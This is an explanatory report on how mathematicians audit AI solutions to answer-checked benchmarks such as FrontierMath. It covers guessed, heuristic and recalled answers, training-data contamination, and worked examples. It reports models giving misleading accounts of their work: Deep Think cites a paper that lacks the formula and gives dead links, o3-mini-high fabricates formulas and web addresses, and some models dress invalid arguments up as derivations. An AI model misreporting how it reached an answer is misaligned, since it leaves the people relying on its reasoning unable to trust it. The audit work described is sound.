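# Mathematicians' audits of AI reasoning on research-level problems with checkable answers

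## What does a correct final answer leave unchecked?

Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems on which researchers compare AI models. Many of the best-known ones in mathematics and science consist of answer-checked problems, which each have one definite answer. A model gets credit when its final answer matches the answer key, without anyone reading the argument behind it. In an audit, an expert reads that argument to judge whether the model derived its correct answer, inferred it from a pattern, guessed it or recalled it from known work. Some mathematicians and other experts audited a few such arguments between 2024 and 2026.

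Most of the audits concern FrontierMath, a set of difficult original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Fewer concern Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects.

### The FrontierMath format

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the leading models all scored so high on older mathematics tests that their results were hard to tell apart. More than 60 mathematicians took part, and the best models at first solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The set now has 338 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

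The problems come in four tiers. Tier 1 is roughly as hard as difficult undergraduate exercises and olympiad problems, but uses more advanced tools. Tier 2 is upper graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions a student meets early in a doctorate. The first three tiers contain 295 of the 338 problems. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025, and 43 problems remain in it, most of them written by professors and postdocs. According to 量子位, an author spends some weeks on a small research project in their own field, then compresses the result into a question that a computer can mark.

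In each attempt, the model receives the problem and the type of object that the answer should be. It can reason in text for up to one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it can run Python code with libraries for algebra, number theory and numerical work. Each run of code can last 30 seconds. When the model is confident, it submits a Python function named "answer", which takes no input and returns the answer, often an integer and sometimes a symbolic expression. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it has to submit in its next message, even if it is not confident. The model gets 1 point if the returned object is correct and 0 otherwise.

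Epoch asks models to explain their reasoning before submitting, but it does not score the explanation, and the submitted function may not contain comments. In some runs, the models could also search the web. Epoch considers this fair because the problems are not public and mathematicians look things up too (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

Because only the final answer is graded, Epoch wanted the problems to be guessproof, meaning that a model should have almost no chance of getting the answer without doing the mathematics. Yes-or-no questions fail this test, as do questions whose answer is likely to be 0 or 1. A model has almost no chance of blindly guessing a forty-digit integer, but it might find one by computing some small cases and extending the pattern. Some contributors seem to have met the goal better than others. In a reply to the early 2025 essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath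 results*, one contributor wrote that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. This contributor had treated guessproofness as a critical constraint on every problem, but said that Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who also contributed, had never fully internalized it.

### Privacy, funding and access

Only twelve of the problems are public. Epoch keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train models on them or on public discussion of them, but this also makes audits harder. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician on the project, conceded in the discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that privacy made the models' improvement harder for the public to see. He said he planned to publish problem authors' comments on the reasoning of one model, o3-mini-high. Outsiders have to take most FrontierMath audits on trust, because they can read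 an expert's conclusions about a solution but rarely the problem or the solution itself.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark, which tests its models among others. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50 holdout problems, for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known the details, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more.

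A developer that has the solutions could train on them, deliberately or not, and its models could then answer from memory. Epoch can test for this roughly by comparing the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with those it lacks. Before the 2026 correction, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems with shared solutions and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems with shared solutions and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. These results don't look like wholesale memorization, but with only 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, a small effect could easily go undetected.

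### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a broader test of the same kind. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025, with about 2,500 expert-written questions on subjects from mathematics and physics to classics. Some questions are multiple choice, and the others require a short exact answer. A correct short answer can be worded differently from the key, so markers, including the testing company Artificial Analysis, commonly use a second language model to decide whether the two are equivalent. The second model only compares the answers, so a wrong derivation that ends in the right expression earns the mark here too.

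### Why nobody reads the argument

Benchmarks grade only final answers mainly because checking them takes far less work than reading proofs. Epoch AI's *AI in math* cites automatic verification as one reason mathematics is such a clear test of AI reasoning. A program can mark hundreds of answers in minutes, for every new model, and two evaluators with the same key will agree. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research problems and has experts grade the full written solutions, brought thirty reviewers together for two days in October 2026 to grade at most fifty solutions, from five systems on ten problems. One run of one model through FrontierMath produces several times that number.

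A model can give a correct final answer without having a proof. For example, a short program puts the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, at about 1.644934, and anyone who tries a few simple multiples of π² will notice that π²/6 begins with the same digits. Proving that the sum is exactly π²/6 took mathematicians most of a century, until Euler did it in the 1730s. On a test that checks only answers, a function that returns π²/6 scores 1 point whether the model found Euler's proof or matched the digits.

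In a video that Epoch produced about Tier 4, Litt said that models can sometimes get hard numerical questions right because guessing an answer can be much easier than proving it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports this in van Doorn and Buzzard's *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean. Buzzard himself argued that writing a problem whose answer can't be guessed would take an amazing compression algorithm, because one number has to stand for a long stretch of accurate reasoning. He thought that FrontierMath made models look more capable than they were and that someone has to check proofs.

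Evidence from early 2025 suggested that a high score on problems with checkable answers may not show that a model can write proofs. OpenAI reported that o3-mini-high solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former olympiad medallist, reports that the same model was slightly worse at problems requiring proofs than he had been in ninth grade. He attributed this to the format, because he had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. Glazer pointed out a weakness in the comparison: OpenAI's high score came from far longer reasoning than the public version allowed, and in those runs the model was fairly good at catching its own errors.

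The gap between answering and proving has since narrowed a great deal. In the October 2026 round of First Proof, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten research problems with full written proofs, and ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine. Buzzard's low opinion of the models is therefore out of date, but his objection to the format still applies, because a model that could prove its answer may find it without a proof when only the final number is scored.

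Litt's second objection would hold even if models never guessed. People know little of the literature, so a person solving a hard problem usually has to work out that some intermediate result ought to exist, and then find or prove it. A model that has absorbed the literature already has that result. Litt told Epoch AI in a January 2026 interview that the same question therefore tests something different in models than in people, and that benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. His interviewer, Epoch's Greg Burnham, described a finding that fits this view. Every FrontierMath problem has ratings for the background knowledge, execution and creativity it requires. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and execution, but the creativity rating made no difference to its scores. Burnham saw the same pattern in GPT-5. The models may have been as creative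 as the problems required, or they may have had ways around the creative step, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

Formal proof removes part of the difficulty. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a newer Epoch benchmark, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which checks every step, so a lucky guess earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems and four other models resolved none. All 68 were open when Epoch chose them, so the low scores mostly reflect how hard the problems are. But Lean doesn't check where a proof came from, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that it can be hard to judge how much of a solution a model reproduced from the literature and how much it worked out itself.

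### What an auditor can read

To find out how a model got its answer, an auditor needs some record of the work, and there are three kinds of record. The raw trace is the full text the model generates while working, including false starts, calculations and changes of approach. Glazer, who had the raw traces of OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run, described them in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* as extremely long, a kind of dialogue with itself in which the model backtracked until it settled on an approach.

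A summarized trace is the shortened account that companies show users in place of the raw trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in 2026, includes something similar, an "abridged chain of thought", alongside proofs of two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. The third kind of record is the write-up, the explanation that a model composes after the raw trace and gives with its final answer. The explanation requested in FrontierMath's prompt is a write-up.

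In the example above, a raw trace would probably contain the computed value 1.644934 and the search for a match. A summary might drop the search, and a write-up might give Euler's argument without mentioning that the model had already settled on π²/6. Even raw traces may be getting less informative. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and says one reason is that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps.

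### Scores at the end of 2026

When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the top score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. On the corrected version, OpenAI lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the 41 private ones, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers.

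In September 2026 Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, 量子位 reported, because Astra had solved the last problem that no model had solved before. A problem counts as solved if at least one model got it right in at least one attempt. This is a weaker condition than one model solving every problem in a single run. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. The distinction hardly matters for Astra, which solved 40 of 41.

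Tiers 1–3 are generally easier. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved half of them before the correction, and later models did far better than it did on the hardest tier, so they very likely answer most of the easier problems too. Models are further from answering most of Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI reports scores with tools of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Most of these problems now have a correct answer from some model, but how the models reached those answers remains open. The question dates from Tier 4's launch, when models had solved three of the problems, counting every attempt by every model. 量子位 notes that all three solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified, and all three counted as solved.

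## How can a correct answer be reached, and how does a reader tell the routes apart?

The three early Tier 4 solutions weren't proofs, but they weren't blind guesses either. Most of what auditors find in correct solutions fits at least one of four labels:

- *Rigorous*: the model proves every step that the answer depends on, or takes it from a correctly stated known theorem.
- *Heuristic*: at least one of those steps is plausible but unproved, such as a pattern seen in small cases.
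- *Guessed*: the model gives no argument that supports the answer, or only an invalid one.
- *Recalled*: the model takes the answer, or the formula that produces it, from known work without deriving it.

No published audit seems to have used all four. They are useful mainly for comparing audits that each had a scheme of their own.

### Finding the steps that matter

To label a solution, a reader works backwards from the final answer and lists the claims the answer depends on, leaving out abandoned attempts and side remarks. For each claim, the reader checks whether the model proved it, cited a known theorem, inferred it from examples or simply asserted it. A single claim inferred from examples makes the whole solution heuristic, even if the model proved the rest. If a claim is false or unsupported, and nothing else in the solution supports the answer, the model guessed.

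A false step doesn't always ruin an argument. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question only asks for |x|. The mistake is harmless because a reader can correct the sign without changing the rest of the argument. In another of their examples, a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The result is right, but digits don't cancel like that, and the mistake is a load-bearing error because nothing else in the argument supports the result.

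Whether a model recalled a step is a separate question from how well it supported that step. A solution can be both recalled and rigorous if the model remembers a proved formula and states it correctly. But almost every proof uses known results, so the reader also has to judge how much work was left after the model remembered one.

One of the public samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* asks how many essentially different lists of four 1000 × 1000 matrices satisfy certain relations. The author's solution starts from the fact that these relations describe the group of permutations of five objects. A standard table gives the sizes of that group's building blocks (its irreducible representations) as 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The answer is the number of ways to combine these blocks, with repeats allowed, so that their sizes total 1000, which is 625,243,878,951. The table is known work,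 but a model that remembered it would still have to work out that it applied and derive the count from it. Such a solution is rigorous, and "recalled" would be a poor description of it, though a fair one for a model that remembered a formula for the answer and put in 1000.

Deciding which steps matter may be the hardest part of the procedure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists look for errors in AI solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They recorded the first false step in each solution because they expected judgements about which step was most responsible for the final answer to be less reliable. They had also tried to record the type of each error, but gave up after a pilot. Their rules don't count omitted proofs or plausible but unsupported claims as errors, so a solution they count as free of errors can be rigorous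 or heuristic.

Mang and colleagues come closest to a full set of labels, although they studied competition problems, which are easier than research-level ones. Four annotators examined solutions in which a small language model had reached the correct answer by unsound reasoning. The model's training had rewarded only correct final answers. The annotators found six types of flaw, and a single solution can have several. The table's last column matches each type to the nearest of the four labels.

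| Type of flaw | Example | Count | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 | Heuristic, or rigorous after a quick check |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 | Guessed |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 | Heuristic |
| Miracle steps | Writing x = 1003 after some confused steps | 21 | Guessed or recalled |
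| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 | Heuristic |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 | Rigorous once corrected, if the rest is sound |

Miracle steps are the hardest for a reader to classify, because the text can look the same whether the model remembered the answer or found it by luck.

### The stack-sorting problem

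On another public FrontierMath sample, a model reached the correct answer both by recall and by heuristic reasoning. The problem concerns the stack-sorting map, a rule s for rearranging a list of different numbers. Write the list as LnR, where n is the largest number, L is whatever comes before it and R is whatever comes after it. Then

s(LnR) = s(L) s(R) n,

and the empty list stays empty. In words, apply the rule to L, then to R, and put n at the end. The rule turns 2 3 1 into 2 1 3, so it doesn't always put a list in order. A descent is a place where the next number is smaller, and 2 1 3 has one descent. The problem asks how many descents remain on average after the rearrangement, if every ordering of the numbers from 1 to n is equally likely. In the version printed in *Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, n is 10¹².

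Nobody can go through all the orderings of a trillion numbers, but small cases are easy. With three numbers, 2 3 1 is the only one of the six orderings that still has a descent afterwards, so the average number of descents is 1/6. The averages for n = 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 1/6 and 5/12. These have no obvious pattern, but one appears after adding 1 to each average and dividing by n + 1.

| n | Average number of descents | (Average + 1) / (n + 1) | Drop from the row above |
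|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 7/24 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 5/12 | 17/60 | 1/120 |

The drops are 1/3!, 1/4! and 1/5!, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If they continue in this way, the average for every n is

(n + 1)(3 − Σ 1/j!) − 1, with j running from 0 to n + 1.

For n = 10¹² this comes to about 281,718,171,540.24.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, an evaluation Google commissioned of its own model, reports that Deep Think solved the problem in two ways. In some runs it recalled the formula and put in the numbers, but credited the formula to a 2000 paper by Mireille Bousquet-Mélou that doesn't contain it. When the evaluators asked about this, Deep Think named the right paper but the wrong journal, and gave links that didn't work. In other runs it tried to derive the formula from scratch, and succeeded only when it calculated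 the averages for small n and guessed how they continued. GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy also solved the problem, though no model did so every time.

### What a proof adds

The formula is correct, and Defant (2020) proved it in *Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting*. For lists of n − 1 numbers, Defant's theorem shows that the number of descents plus one has average n(3 − Σ 1/j!), with j running from 0 to n. Replacing n by n + 1 and subtracting 1 gives the formula above.

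A natural first attempt at a proof runs into trouble because the average number of descents can't be worked out from the averages for shorter lists alone. Every descent in s(L) s(R) n lies inside s(L), inside s(R) or at the join between them. The last number in s(L) is always the largest number in L, so there is a descent at the join exactly when that number is larger than the first number in s(R), which depends on how the rule has rearranged R. Defant wrote that there was no apparent way to use standard methods even to show that the average, divided by n, approaches a limit.

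Defant's proof instead uses free probability, a theory of random quantities for which the order of multiplication matters. It packs all the averages into a single power series. If Dₙ is the number of descents plus one for a random list of n − 1 numbers, then the average of Dₙ divided by n is the coefficient of zⁿ in

(1 + 2z − eᶻ) / (1 − z).

Dividing a series by 1 − z replaces each coefficient with the running total of the coefficients up to that point. The terms 1 and 2z add 3 to the total, and eᶻ takes away 1/0! + 1/1! + ⋯ + 1/n!. This accounts for the 3 and the factorials, which the small cases only suggest. It also shows that the average divided by n approaches 3 − e, or about 0.28. The same method gives the spread of the number of descents around its average and similar results for other families of lists.

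A proof matters even when a guessed formula is correct, because similar patterns can fail. Another sample problem in *FrontierMath problems* asks for the number of points on the curve x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) of size 5¹⁸. A computer count gives 6 points for the field of size 5, 26 for size 25 and 126 for size 125. These counts fit the formula 5ⁿ + 1, which also holds for the next two fields but fails at size 5⁶. A model that used the formula would answer 5¹⁸ + 1, which is too low by 11,718,750.

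The published solution starts from the same three counts. It then uses the Weil conjectures, which have been proved. They imply that the number of points for every n depends on the same six complex numbers, which come in three pairs. Three counts are enough to determine these numbers, and the correct answer, 5¹⁸ + 6 · 5⁹ + 1, follows. Without the Weil conjectures, the three counts would be weak evidence for any formula.

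Mathematicians distinguish proved results from observed patterns in their own work. In the same paper as the stack-sorting theorem, Defant described a pattern in the positions of the odd numbers among the first fourteen terms of another sequence, and stated it as a conjecture.

The stack-sorting sample also shows a limit of the guessproof design, because four small cases are enough to suggest the formula. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, put the chance of a lucky guess below 1% and said reviewers checked that pattern matching generally couldn't replace understanding. Epoch AI considers this sample more straightforward than the problems it aims for even in the lower tiers, but the shortcut has worked on others. In Epoch AI's survey of o3-mini-high's reasoning, one mathematician described a solution in which the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get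 the answer without trying to prove it. Epoch calls this "cheesing", and in the terms used here the solution was heuristic.

### The snail problem

For stack-sorting, Deep Think's text makes it fairly clear where the formula came from, because the model either cites a source or lists small cases. For a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it is much harder to tell where the answer came from.

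Turbo the snail has to get from the top row to the bottom row of a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. The board has 2022 hidden monsters, one in each row except the first and last, and no two share a column. When Turbo runs into a monster, he returns to the top row and starts a new attempt, remembering what he has seen. The fewest attempts that guarantee he gets across is 3, although trying one column after another could take up to 2023, because only one column has no monster.

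Two attempts can't be enough. The first cell Turbo enters in the second row may hold a monster. On his next attempt, he has to enter the third row through a different column, and the first cell he enters there may hold a monster too.

Three attempts are enough if Turbo uses the first to walk along the second row until he finds its monster. If that monster isn't at the edge of the board, he next tries to pass it on the left, stepping down to the third row and moving sideways until he is directly under it. If a monster in the third row stops him, he does the same on the right. The third row has only one monster, so one of the two ways is open. Once he is under the first monster, he can go straight down, because that column has no other monster. If the first monster is at the edge, he needs a staircase-shaped route instead.

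Epoch AI gave Deep Think the problem ten times. In four runs the model answered 3, but its reasoning was completely incorrect. It sent Turbo down two adjacent columns, then tried to prove that some third attempt must succeed without saying what that attempt was. No such proof is possible, because Turbo can't be sure of succeeding on the third attempt if the monsters in those two columns are in diagonally adjacent cells. In another four runs Deep Think answered 2022, with a strategy of trying the 2021 middle columns first. A test that checked only final answers would have scored the model four out of ten, but Epoch wanted a proof and counted no run as a success.

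Under the test for load-bearing errors, the four correct answers count as guesses because the only argument offered for them is invalid. But the problem and its solution were public before Deep Think's training cut-off, so the model may have remembered the answer, 3. Epoch therefore treats correct answers to this problem only as evidence that the model can reproduce known results.

Both explanations have some support. Three is a strange number to guess when the obvious strategy needs about two thousand attempts, which suggests the model remembered the answer. But a model that remembered it well would be unlikely to say 2022 just as often. Both facts would fit if the model half-remembered the answer, or if it got a hint from trying smaller boards, which Deep Think could have done by running code it didn't show. The written solutions aren't enough to tell which happened.

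*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as near-exact reproduction that usually fails when the wording changes more than slightly. An evaluator can guard against it by replacing the original question with many altered versions. Changing the size of the board doesn't help with the snail problem, because the answer is also 3 for larger boards of the same shape. An evaluator would have to change the rules so that the answer changed too. The paper's definition is narrower than the "recalled" label, because a model that remembers Defant's formula and applies it to a new value of n has recalled the key step without repeating an answer word for word.

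Another approach is to ask for the answer without any reasoning. Mang and colleagues did this with their small model and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. The correct answer was included for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. One of the benchmarks has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues conclude that memorization probably contributes to miracle steps, though they don't rule out other shortcuts.

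This seems a fair reading, but the test shows only that the model could reach the answer without written reasoning, not that it had seen the answer before. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test on a model like Deep Think, which Epoch could use only through Google's chat app.

### Borderline cases

A computation is a proof if it correctly checks every case of a problem with finitely many cases, even if a mathematician would learn little from it. The same holds when a theorem reduces an infinite problem to a few checked cases, as with the points on the curve. A numerical approximation is rigorous if it comes with a proven error bound. Another public sample problem is to find the first seven decimal places of the density of a certain set of primes. The solution in *FrontierMath problems* computes part of an infinite sum and proves that the total error is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A model that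 ran the same program and stopped when the digits no longer changed would get the same answer heuristically.

Readers also have to check the code, which is easy to get wrong. Three readers found errors in the code and solution that Epoch first posted for the curve problem.

A wrong citation matters less if the theorem itself is true. Deep Think's mistake about Bousquet-Mélou makes its solution harder to check, but the formula is still a theorem and the label is still "recalled". Similarly, the mathematicians who judged AI proofs for *RMA* (2026), a paper on AI agents for research mathematics, could pass a solution that needed only minor revisions, such as a corrected citation.

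*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical arguments step by step, instructs annotators to mark a step incorrect if it uses a real theorem where the theorem's conditions don't hold. Models also make up theorems. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, a benchmark of research-level proofs, report that models frequently invent results and present them as existing ones to reach an answer. If the answer depends on an invented result that happens to be true, the solution is at best heuristic, and if nothing else supports the result, the solution is a guess. A reader who recognizes a theorem's name but doesn't look it up can easily miss either problem.

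A method can be valid even if the problem's author didn't have it in mind. For example, one contest problem is to find where a parabola meets a copy of itself rotated by 60°. Most models work out the equation of the rotated curve and solve a fourth-degree equation, while Deep Think simplified the calculation by using the fact that rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin. Both methods can be rigorous. Epoch's cheesing ratings measure how far a solution departs from the intended reasoning, so they don't translate directly into the four labels.

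Unintended methods can also involve recall. Epoch AI describes a contributor who believed a formula behind his problem had never appeared in the literature. An AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

The hardest borderline case is probably a sound idea with gaps, and existing audits treat it differently. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a missing proof as an error. The reviewers for *RMA* could call an argument "inconclusive" if it had a gap that might be repairable. Schmitt and colleagues let each problem's author award zero to three points for progress, so a good idea can earn partial credit. *Hard2Verify* has stricter rules. When a model says that a second case follows in the same way as the first, annotators have to check that it does. The same solution could therefore count as free of errors in one audit and as a failure in another.

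A sensible way to apply the four labels is to ask whether the missing step is routine or is the main difficulty of the problem. If a competent reader could fill the gap in a few lines, as with the unchecked division by x, it seems pedantic to call the solution less than rigorous. If the gap contains the main difficulty, the solution is heuristic, even when the rest is correct. Someone who extrapolated the stack-sorting formula and then did the arithmetic with a trillion perfectly would still have skipped nearly all of the mathematics. Experts may disagree about what counts as routine, especially outside their own fields. Epoch AI's FrontierMath prompt also doesn't ask for a proof, so a gap in the explanation may be a step that the model worked out but didn't write down.

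## What did fourteen mathematicians find in o3-mini-high's reasoning?

In December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, Elliot Glazer posted on X a rough tally of the FrontierMath problems that models had solved. About 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. He added that most of the Tier 3 "solutions", and many of those in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". OpenAI had reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a Second Thoughts blog post, quotes Glazer's remark and tries to work out what it meant for o3.

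Glazer also explained in the thread that Epoch's creativity rating estimates how many hours an expert would need to find a problem's key ideas. A model that extends a pattern from small cases avoids most of the work of finding those ideas, even on a Tier 3 problem.

Even with shortcuts, models did much worse on the harder tiers. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Tier 1 makes up 20% of the benchmark, and Tiers 2 and 3 make up 40% each. If the mix was similar when Glazer wrote, a Tier 1 problem was about eight times as likely to be solved as a Tier 3 problem.

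The remark is hard to use as evidence, though, because Glazer was writing about models in general and didn't give examples, define a shortcut or say how many problems were solved. A tenth of them was probably a handful, so "most" may mean three or four solutions. The blogger asked Glazer what he meant but had no reply when the post went up. The blogger guessed that o3 had earned its score without much creativity, and that perhaps a quarter of the problems were easier than intended for a model that knew an enormous number of facts and tricks and had 1,000 tries at finding one that worked.

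### Who read what

In 2025 Epoch AI replaced the rough tally with a survey, asking fourteen mathematicians to read and rate 29 of o3-mini-high's raw traces. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had recently outscored the average team of mathematicians in a competition on FrontierMath problems, but Epoch thought such scores gave little insight into what the models could do or why.

At least one of the published comments is by the problem's own author. The survey very probably contains the problem authors' comments that Glazer had planned to publish. Authors are well placed to notice a shortcut because they know which solution they intended.

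OpenAI supplied the traces after running the model on part of the benchmark with its own scaffold (the software that prompts a model, gives it tools and collects its answers). Epoch usually can't see raw traces. It received only some of those from this run and had no access to the code or tools used to produce them.

The scaffold may have made a large difference to o3-mini-high's score, which was 11% in Epoch's own test and 32% in OpenAI's. In the discussion under *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer wrote that Epoch didn't know what explained the higher score. He suggested several possible explanations: extreme amounts of computing power, tools, scaffolding or majority voting, in which a model tries a problem many times and submits its most common answer. If the 29 traces came from the high-scoring run, as seems likely, the mathematicians were reading reasoning the model produced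 when it was performing near its best.

Thirteen of the 29 traces (45%) ended in a correct answer. This is well above 32%, so the sample may overrepresent successes, although a sample this small could also differ by chance.

Some of the 29 may even be misclassified as correct or incorrect. The survey came out a year before Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026, and some benchmark errors change an answer. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a mistake in the statement of the stack-sorting sample. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

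The survey also describes how one model reasoned in early 2025, and that model is long out of date. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability.

### The ratings

The mathematicians rated several features of each trace from 1 to 5 and added written comments. Epoch AI published the ratings as charts and gave only a few of the figures in the text. The last column below converts those figures into whole numbers of traces, assuming each trace received one rating.

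| What the mathematicians assessed | Traces | Result | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to bring in relevant mathematical results | All 29 | 3 or higher on about 66% | 19 |
| Cheesing | 13 correct | 5, meaning none, more often than not | At least 7 |
| How close a wrong answer came to being right | 16 incorrect | Very close in about 18% | 3 |
| Resemblance to a human mathematician | All 29, apparently | Opinions varied | Not given |
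| Hallucinations (present or absent) | All 29 | Present in about 75% | 22 |

The cheesing ratings are the most direct evidence of how the model reached its correct answers. Epoch borrowed the term from video games to describe cases in which a model "essentially guesses an answer" without going through all the intended reasoning. It found cheesing in "a substantial minority" of the 13 correct traces, which means six at most.

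### The unproved conjecture

Epoch's example of cheesing is the solution mentioned in the previous section, in which the model reached a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and relied on it. The intended solution included a proof, but the mathematician who read the trace wrote that the model "does not even attempt to prove that conjecture".

Epoch's phrase "essentially guesses" may understate the strength of this heuristic solution. The model would have had good reason to believe its conjecture if it had checked thousands of cases, but very little if it had checked only three. Outsiders can't tell how strong its evidence was, because the problem is private and Epoch doesn't describe that evidence.

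The mathematician thought the model fell well short of a human mathematician because it didn't try to prove what it had discovered. Fedotov (2025) was more forgiving in *Paperwatch 11.06.2025*, a digest of AI research, pointing out that many mathematicians draft proofs with logical gaps and fill them afterwards. But the model never went back to the gap. Its answer was correct and earned full marks, though a mathematician who stopped there would have only a conjecture to publish.

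Glazer's tally and the survey are compatible, even though he stressed shortcuts and most of the correct traces had none. If "most" meant three-quarters of the Tier 3 solutions and "many" meant a third of those in Tier 2, shortcuts would account for about a quarter of all the problems solved, which would also be a substantial minority.

The comparison is rough because the problems solved in OpenAI's run were spread differently across the tiers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported o3-mini-high solving more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems, only slightly below its overall score of 32%. Tier 3 makes up 40% of the benchmark, so its problems would make up about a third of those solved, compared with a tenth in Glazer's tally. In Epoch's own tests, a version of the model with less reasoning time did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers.

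Surprisingly, the model barely struggled more as the problems got harder. Shortcuts could explain this if they were as common in Tier 3 as Glazer thought. The essay gives a slightly different explanation, that similar shares of the easier and harder problems turned out to need few ideas. A breakdown of the cheesing ratings by tier would help decide between these explanations, but Epoch didn't publish one.

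### Near misses

The survey also found the opposite problem, in which good reasoning got no credit because the final answer was wrong. One such trace concerned partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers, such as 4 = 3 + 1. The model had apparently found the right quantity for each n, but it left out the one remaining step, which was to add up the results from n = 0 to a limit that Epoch AI redacted. The problem's author wrote, "I am so impressed by this."

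A test that checks only answers gave the partition trace 0 points and the trace with the unproved conjecture 1 point, though the partition trace may well contain more of the intended mathematics. Only about three of the 16 incorrect traces came very close, and the quality of the reasoning in the rest varied widely.

### Hallucinations in correct solutions

About three-quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, often misstated terms and formulas. One mathematician noted that the model would name a relevant formula but fail to reproduce it, and would often write "(…)" in place of the details. It also had trouble with tools, and one reviewer reported that it tried to fetch information from many made-up web addresses.

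About 22 of the 29 traces, or three-quarters, contained a hallucination, but only 16 ended in a wrong answer. Even if all 16 of those contained a hallucination, about six of the 13 traces with correct answers must have contained one too.

An invented formula does no harm if the model later drops it, and Glazer had found the model fairly good at catching its own errors, so the hallucinations don't show that six correct answers rested on false mathematics. An audit would have to count the hallucinations that the solutions depended on, and Epoch AI doesn't report that number. The 75% figure therefore shows how unreliable the model's memory was, but it isn't an error rate for the solutions.

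It is harder to call a solution recalled when the model remembers only the name of a formula. The model might then derive the formula, reconstruct it from examples or invent something that looks right. A reader of the raw trace can at least see where the formula is missing and what the model put in its place.

### Wide knowledge, few ideas

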